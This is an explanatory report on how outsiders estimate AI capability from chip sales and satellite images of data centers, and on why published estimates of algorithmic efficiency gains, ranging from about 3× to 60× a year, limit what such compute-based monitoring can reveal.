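# Algorithmic progress that compute-based monitoring of AI cannot see

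## What counting chips and data centers can and cannot show

Compute-based monitoring means judging how advanced a country's or company's artificial intelligence is from the hardware behind it. An analyst counts the specialized chips a developer has bought, finds the data centers that house them, and estimates how much electricity those buildings draw. The amount of calculation the hardware can perform, called compute, has been a fairly good guide to who can build the strongest AI systems. But it is incomplete because developers keep finding methods that get more out of the same chips, and satellite images of a data center don't show which methods its owner uses.

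States want such estimates because they may one day act on them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff modeled on nuclear deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that bids for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) should expect rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes. The paper foresees responses ranging from espionage, through covert tampering with training and open cyberattacks, to missile strikes on data centers and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. The threat deters only if rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one early enough, and other analysts dispute that they can. A state that misjudges how the hardware is being used could strike a data center that only runs AI models for customers, or miss the dangerous project.

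### From chips to capability

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which use very large collections of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and, when an output is wrong, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides developing and using a model into stages. In pre-training, the stage that takes the most computation, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model on narrower datasets and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Once the model is in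 use, each answer to a user requires further computation, called inference. Running one copy of the model takes far fewer chips than training it did, but a popular service runs many copies.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

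Chip fleets contain different models, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, based on the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures use the chips' specified speeds, and real performance can differ.

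On paper, an H100 chip performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, one chip would need about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 chips would need about six days (longer in practice, since no run keeps every chip fully busy). A chip count gives a rate of calculation, so to work out the compute behind one model, the analyst must also know how long the chips ran and what share of them worked on it.

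Researchers have found empirically that more compute tends to produce a better model. As they add compute, weights and data, a language model's error at predicting the next word falls smoothly along a power law, known as a scaling law. Developers have invested heavily on the strength of this pattern. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. They also noted that scaling laws predict particular skills less reliably, and that a specialized model can be powerful with little compute. AlphaFold 2, for example, became superhuman at predicting protein structures using under 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

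Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the link between training compute and performance on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Among the top scorers, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. This is the best case for counting chips, but it is specific to its period. The study left out models trained to reason at length before they answer, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

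### Why compute looked like the thing to watch

Writers on AI policy have pointed to the importance of hardware since at least 2018. Sastry and colleagues later made a detailed case for governing compute, based on four properties that distinguish it from the other inputs to AI.

Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and the data centers that hold such clusters can cover several football fields. It is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can cut others off from it, for example by unplugging the network cable. While one party uses the chip, nobody else can. Algorithms lack both properties, since a published or stolen method can be copied for free; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look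 up their speed on a data sheet. Its supply chain is concentrated as well. At the time of the paper, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs, the main type of AI chip.

Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI training on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. Compute was rated high on all four, and no other input was rated high on any. Algorithms were rated low on detectability and excludability, because outsiders have trouble seeing them and nobody can withdraw a method once it is published. Data was rated low on detectability and concentration of supply, and talent only on quantifiability. The remaining ratings were all medium.

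Governments had started to act on this logic before the paper appeared. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A presidential order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Sastry and colleagues listed algorithmic progress among the limits of their own proposal, because each year it takes less compute to reach a given level of capability. They answered that the frontier keeps advancing too, so the most capable models would still come from the few actors with the most chips. That helps a monitor who wants to know who is ahead, but it does little for one who is worried about anyone having a specific capability, such as help with designing a pathogen.

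### What an outsider can observe

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. For most of its estimates, the high end of the range is about twice the low end. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

Sales figures do not show where the chips went, so the analyst turns to buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data center database, gives three features that together set an AI data center apart from a warehouse: cooling units around the walls or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Building and air quality permits often fill in the rest. Cooling matters most for the arithmetic, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat:

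- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

Analysts estimate a cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the type of cooler can still make an estimate badly wrong. The first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

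The method works without the site owner's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it runs two models of Huawei's Ascend chip. Epoch AI judged that one of its buildings was in operation, partly because a satellite image showed the colored smears that turning fans leave. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the whole site had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such comparisons are valuable to a government that wants to know how far behind China's hardware is.

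As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its public database, which concentrates on the United States, covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. An intelligence agency could presumably find more, but some sites would be hard for anyone to detect. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, and Sastry and colleagues pointed out that a determined state could build underground or inside another industrial plant.

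Even a perfect count of chips would not show who uses them or for what. ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips at the site covered in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which has about 123,000 H100-equivalents and is one and a half times the size of Horinger. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), while much of Google's is not available to its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia to serve users, and has no current plans to train models on them. Counting cooling towers could not have revealed this, and DeepSeek could change its plans without any new construction.

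### Effective compute

Suppose a monitor overcame all this and knew exactly how much calculation went into a rival's model. The monitor would still lack half of the sum. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. In symbols:

E = C × A

C is physical compute in FLOP. A is algorithmic efficiency, which includes improvements in data and training methods as well as in the algorithms themselves, and is set to 1 in some baseline year. If A is 5, each FLOP does what would have taken five in the baseline year. Treating A as a single number is a simplification, since some improvements help more on larger runs.

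Suppose a leading state trains its best model with 10²⁶ FLOP and a rival uses a quarter of that, 2.5 × 10²⁵. A monitor who sees only physical compute, C, would report a comfortable four-to-one lead. But if algorithmic efficiency, A, is 2 for the leader and 10 for the rival, the leader's effective compute is 2 × 10²⁶ and the rival's is 2.5 × 10²⁶. The rival is ahead even though the monitor counted every chip correctly.

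How much of A is really invisible depends on who else has it. Write A as P × S, where P stands for public progress (methods that any competent developer can take from papers and released models) and S for private progress, which one developer has and the others lack. When the monitor compares two developers, P appears on both sides and cancels:

E₁ / E₂ = (C₁ / C₂) × (S₁ / S₂)

In the example, P could be 2 for both states, and the rival could have a private advantage of 5. Public progress would then not have affected the comparison, and the whole error would come from S.

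Public progress does matter for absolute questions, such as whether a cluster of a certain size could train a model with some dangerous skill. Each year, it lets developers train more capable models under a fixed FLOP limit. A monitor can keep up by lowering the limit. Many developers release their models' weights, and often the size of the training data too, so an outsider can work out how much compute a model took and test what it can do. Outsiders can't track private progress this way, and leading laboratories have grown more secretive. Sastry and colleagues contrasted OpenAI's openness about GPT-2 in 2019 with how little it disclosed about GPT-4 in 2023.

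Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the two kinds separately by splitting each model's score into parts explained by its compute, release date and developer, plus a remainder. Over roughly two years, shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. Efficiency differed more between developers, with DeepSeek using its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. The remainder was also large. Among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. An analyst who knew a developer's usual efficiency could therefore still badly misjudge its next model.

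These factors probably overstate the private advantage at the frontier. The most efficient developers in the data tended to build small models, and some of the remaining advantage reflects specialization, which may not carry over to other tasks. Training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the same period and far outweighed everything else. The estimates are also weakest for the laboratories a rival state would most want to understand. OpenAI's efficiency is estimated at about ten times that of a small developer, but one standard error either way gives a range of 1.4 to about 80 times, and the compute figures for large closed models are themselves outsiders' guesses. All 809 models had been released, so the data exclude methods that laboratories have so far used only on internal models.

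## How fast algorithms improve, and how the rate is measured

Researchers usually state the speed of algorithmic progress as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, a developer who needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today to train a model of a given capability would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year from now and 10²⁴ the year after that. Some papers instead give a halving time, the number of months it takes for the requirement to fall by half. A halving time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/T), so 8 months is about 2.8× a year.

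Published central estimates of algorithmic progress run from about 3× to about 60× a year, and many have error bars nearly as wide as that range. The estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers know or estimate a model's training compute, release date and test scores, and they credit better methods with whatever improvement the compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after counting capital and labor. If researchers misjudge how much compute contributes, their estimate of algorithmic progress will therefore be wrong too.

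### A scaling law with a time term

The estimate that most later work starts from covers 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected 231 language models for which they knew the size, the amount of training data, the publication date and the loss (the error in predicting the next word) on standard text collections such as WikiText. They began with a scaling law that other researchers had fitted in 2022:

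L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

To bring in progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each weight and each token count for more every year. Both errors then shrink over time even if N and D stay fixed:

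L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−u(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−v(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication year and Y₀ a baseline year. A year of progress divides the data error by e^v, the same reduction a developer would get by multiplying the data by e^(v/β). By the same reasoning, it is equivalent to multiplying the number of weights by e^(u/α). Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(u/α + v/β).

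On this data, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which later writers tend to round to 3. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

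The formula compounds a constant rate over many years, which produces totals that are hard to believe. It implies that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, but the data don't directly show a gain of even half that size. The estimate also leaves out everything developers do after pre-training, and the period it covers ends just as that work was becoming important.

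### One scale for many benchmarks

Any newer estimate needs a measure of capability that stays useful for several years. Most benchmarks don't, because models go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them correctly within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

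The method gives every model a capability, and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A program adjusts these numbers until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Researchers can compare two models scored on different benchmarks if other models were scored on both. The calculation uses neither training compute nor release dates, so researchers can later check capability against both.

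On the public version of the scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The index summarizes performance fairly well, explaining on average about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But a single number hides specialization. Claude models did better at coding than the index predicted, and worse on a test that involves images.

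A monitor might be able to use the index as an alarm for faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no speed-up, and it can only score models that someone outside the laboratory has been able to test.

With capability on one scale, the paper estimated algorithmic progress in two steps, based on this relationship:

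capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The first step finds k, which says how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone. For this, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms and data and differ in training compute, so differences in method can't distort the result. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. (GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the paper's original scale.)

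The second step uses this k to work out b, the quality of the methods, for every other model with a known training compute. Among models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match that gain with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the central estimate is 6× a year.

That figure depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year (interval 1× to 10×). Using Llama 3.1 gives 20× (7× to 50×), because its scores rose less with compute, so more of the improvement is attributed to better methods. The three values of k were estimated from 12 models in total, all from one company.

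### A line through the cheapest models

The other common method needs no formula for how compute turns into capability. The researcher picks a capability level, lists, in order of release, the models that have reached it, and marks each one that took less training compute than any before it. The researcher then fits a straight line to the marked models, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. The researcher repeats this for other levels and combines the slopes.

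Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks. Across the 12 capability levels that yielded a slope, the required compute fell by between 2× and about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted more was 57×, which is the source of the 60× in the title. Scher's overall guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

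For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better on a range of tests after only 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training. That elevenfold saving is equivalent to about 47× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older one, and this longer output offsets part of the saving in training.

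Ho, Denain and colleagues had also tried the line method. Their estimates across ten capability levels ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They put these estimates in an appendix because they considered them less reliable than those from their main method. Scher disagreed, pointing out that the crucial number in their main method comes from those 12 Llama models.

### Catching up and taking the lead

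The line method measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how fast better methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. A government needs the catch-up rate to judge how quickly dangerous skills could spread, and the frontier rate to judge whether a rival could take the lead. The frontier rate is harder to measure because it depends on experiments nobody ran, such as training a 2020 model with 2026 amounts of compute.

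Followers know the capability is within reach, and they can often read about how the leader got there. They can also train their own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. Copying a capability this way takes much less compute, but it requires a model that already has the capability. The first developer to reach a level may also have used more compute than necessary to get there early, in which case some of the later saving comes from cutting waste.

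Mertens and colleagues found that the two rates can differ widely. Between January 2023 and early 2025, the least compute used to reach a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. But the gain shared by all developers was 7.5×, or about 3× a year, and extra compute alone could account for all of the improvement at the top of the ranking.

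Two attempts to examine progress at fixed compute more directly gave conflicting results. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The best available models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the central estimates imply that about half of that improvement would have continued if training compute had stayed fixed.

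Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve of the highest scores developers were reaching at each level of pre-training compute. On four of the six, curves drawn from earlier models still fitted later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematics, the attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising. The stable results on four benchmarks are hard to reconcile with a general rate of 10× a year, which should have raised attainable scores on all six, although scores can't rise much on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered.

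A catch-up rate of 20× a year therefore suggests that a project with a twentieth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about a year, but not that a project with as much compute as the leader could pull ahead by a factor of 20 in that time. Some of the gains that reduce the compute that small models need may do little for the largest ones.

### What could be wrong with the numbers

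The time-term method assumes that every laboratory is equally efficient in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that laboratories differ in efficiency and choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If better methods instead let laboratories succeed with less data, the fit understates the effect of data, and the estimate is too high.

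Whitfill proved this for a simplified version of the formula, then ran simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes. When the true rate was 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% if data and quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much the simulation assumes laboratories differ.

Some evidence suggests that the bias makes progress look too fast. In controlled experiments, where the algorithms stay the same, β (the exponent for data) is about 0.37, but in the 2024 fit it was about 0.04. Progress in the use of data equals v/β, so a β that is nine times too small makes this progress look about nine times too fast. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to about six years. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ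 for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI.

The 2025 paper partly addresses this problem by estimating k from models that share the same methods. When the researchers instead estimated k from all models at once, as a simpler study would have done, the rate dropped from 6× to 2.7× a year (1.1× to 6.5×). But using model families solves the problem only if other developers' models respond to compute in much the same way as the three families of Llama models.

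Missing data can also distort the line method in either direction, because the leading laboratories' models enter the data with guessed compute figures or not at all. OpenAI's o1 was plausibly the first model at the level of xAI's Grok 3 and may have needed less compute, but Scher had no reliable figure for it. The line for that level therefore starts with Grok 3, which may make the fall in compute look too steep. If closed laboratories also trained the later models that used the least compute, leaving those out makes the fall look too gentle.

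Errors in the compute figures don't average out either. The line method always picks the model with the lowest figure, so it tends to pick models whose compute is underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× a year, until Scher found mistakes in the figures for a couple of models. Short gaps between releases can produce even more extreme rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month, that saving would amount to more than 200 million× a year.

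Developers also train their models for the tests. The index that Scher used includes newer tests of skills such as operating software tools, which hardly any developers were training for in 2023. Later models look more efficient partly because they were trained for those tasks. Reasoning models have a further advantage because part of their score comes from extra computation during use, which isn't counted as training compute. Anson Ho thought the measured rate of progress needed only a small discount for training aimed at the tests, because some of the improvement carries over to other work.

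A commenter on Scher's post argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Many people believe that their developers made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute, so any competent follower would look very efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter accepted that the claim had been wrong but still thought the drop was large for removing two models. The estimates for some individual levels are much more sensitive to which models are included. The line for one of the lowest levels is based on three models, and removing one of them can change the rate from 70× a year to anything from almost no progress to 10 million× a year.

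The critic also suggested estimating separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. This would help a monitor, because it matters a great deal whether the leader is already efficient. Both eventually agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress.

### How one forecast turned out

To test their views, Scher and the critic each forecast the least compute that would have been needed, by 29 September 2026, to train a model that scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth, with an interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

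The forecasts can't be checked as written, because Artificial Analysis has changed its index and no current score corresponds to the old 65. Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026) listed a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at 43.5 in April 2026, while Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Reasoning)* lists the same model at 18.

Other comparisons suggest that a much smaller model caught up quickly. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the DeepSeek model an ECI of 144, and its *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives the same score to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which came out less than five months later. The successor to that Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also appears to beat the DeepSeek model on a later version of the Artificial Analysis index, scoring 43.5 against the 32.9 reported in Design for Online's *DeepSeek*.

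The Alibaba models have 35 billion weights but use only about 3 billion for each token, according to Alibaba Cloud's description of Qwen3.6. Training them takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP per trillion tokens, by the 6 × N × D rule with N as the number of weights in use. If Alibaba used as much data as it did for the similar Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total would be roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of what DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took.

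That saving would be smaller than either person's central forecast but well inside both intervals. It would fall outside the critic's interval if Alibaba had used more than 55 trillion tokens. Scher's central forecast would be right if Alibaba used only about 10 trillion, or if another developer matched DeepSeek with less compute before the deadline.

### Where the estimates stand

In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considered most of these problems and gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes post-training. Ho stressed that the number was a judgment and might change from day to day. The review also lists a separate estimate of 3× by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

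| Estimate | Basis | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models from 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Capability index, with k from 12 Llama models | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, line method | Ten capability levels | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across levels |
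| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | Line method, 12 capability levels, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted); overall guess 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), 2026 | Judgment based on the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

These rows are less independent than they look, because Anson Ho worked on four of the six and Scher relied on Epoch AI's compute figures. Other kinds of evidence also point to several-fold progress each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark. Ho's review translates that improvement into 2× to 5× a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. His remark was informal, but he can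 see methods that outsiders can't.

Prices offer another check on the rate of progress. The cost of getting a model to reach a fixed score has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, but much of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. One study of openly released models removed the effect of hardware and found a drop of about 3× a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). These figures are for the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them.

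Papers in the second half of 2026 continued to use these estimates but did not clearly improve on them. As of September, Ho's review was still the newest work on the overall rate in Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still gave a range of 3× to 60× a year. Some authors prefer the low end. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) noted estimates of 3× and 6×, then combined algorithmic progress with better and more plentiful hardware to estimate that effective compute grows about 10× a year, which it described as conservative.

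The choice of rate matters greatly for a monitor. Suppose a treaty limits training compute, and its inspectors want to keep lowering the limit so that it always rules out the same capabilities. After two years, they would have to cut it to a quarter of its original level at the low end of Ho's interval, and to 1/2,500 at the high end.

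## Where the efficiency gains come from and whether they need large computers

How often inspectors would have to lower such a limit depends on whether the efficiency gains apply to models of every size or only to very large ones. Suppose a researcher finds a training method that halves the compute a model needs, whether the model has 10 million weights or 100 billion. The researcher can test it on a few chips, and a hidden project can apply it to the hardware it already has, without anything showing up in chip orders or satellite images. Another method might do nothing for a small model but cut the compute for a very large one by nine-tenths. Even developers who know that method need a large cluster to benefit from it, and outsiders have some chance of seeing a large cluster.

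Researchers describe the difference with a quantity called compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

Both methods must reach the same performance, and C is the compute the new method uses. If f is the same at every C, the gain is scale-independent. If f rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and the A in the formula for effective compute varies with how much compute the developer has.

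### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred from a scaling law with a time term. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million weights, a very small version of the design behind nearly all current language models. In ablation experiments, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

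Most components made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from rescaling the signals before each layer of the network instead of after it. A newer optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) gave 1.67×, a better way of encoding word order 1.44×, and a newer activation function 1.17×. The schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments during training made less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. Four changes together gave a 1.33× gain instead of the expected 3.55×. All the tested changes since the LSTM, the type of network that came before the Transformer, gave 7.9× instead of the expected 21.7×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Swapping out single parts therefore exaggerates what each part contributed. When they added other researchers' estimates for improvements outside their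 own tests, including better datasets, the total came to about 76×, which still left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with the training run

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, while a Transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. To the best results at each level of compute, they fitted this curve:

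loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A is here just a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster. Setting the two losses equal shows how the Transformer's advantage grows:

f(C) ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Ten times more compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Within the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. An older "retro" version of the Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so the components researchers added after 2017 barely changed how the design scales.

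The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting guidance, published in 2020, to spend most of any extra compute on more weights. In 2022 other researchers showed that weights and data should grow at about the same rate. Following the earlier guidance reduced efficiency slightly in small runs and more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas rather than by experiment, and they assumed that developers had followed the 2020 advice.

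They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023. At that level, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 352×, rebalancing data and model size for 3.7×, and everything else for 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, within a factor of 6.5 of the gain they set out to explain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total is only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give hardware over ten years.

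The headline figure is extrapolated to some 65,000 times the compute of the largest Transformer in the experiments, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. An LSTM that matched the 2023 Transformer would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, hundreds of millions of times more than the largest LSTM in the experiments. Anson Ho, reviewing an earlier version for Epoch AI, called this "heroically extrapolating". With the curves pinned at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would fall to 485× if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller and rise to 35,860× if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

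The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for how large that advantage was in 2023. This growth also changes how to read the annual rates of progress. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with size, the time-term method would record a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, even though nobody had improved an algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which one series of increasingly large models improves by 63% a year if they measure it against LSTMs but does not improve if they measure it against ordinary Transformers.

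A developer who wants the full 3,360× efficiency gain needs far more computing power than a desktop computer provides, but far less than the data centers that analysts find in satellite images. On paper, 100 H100s can perform the required 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about 18 hours.

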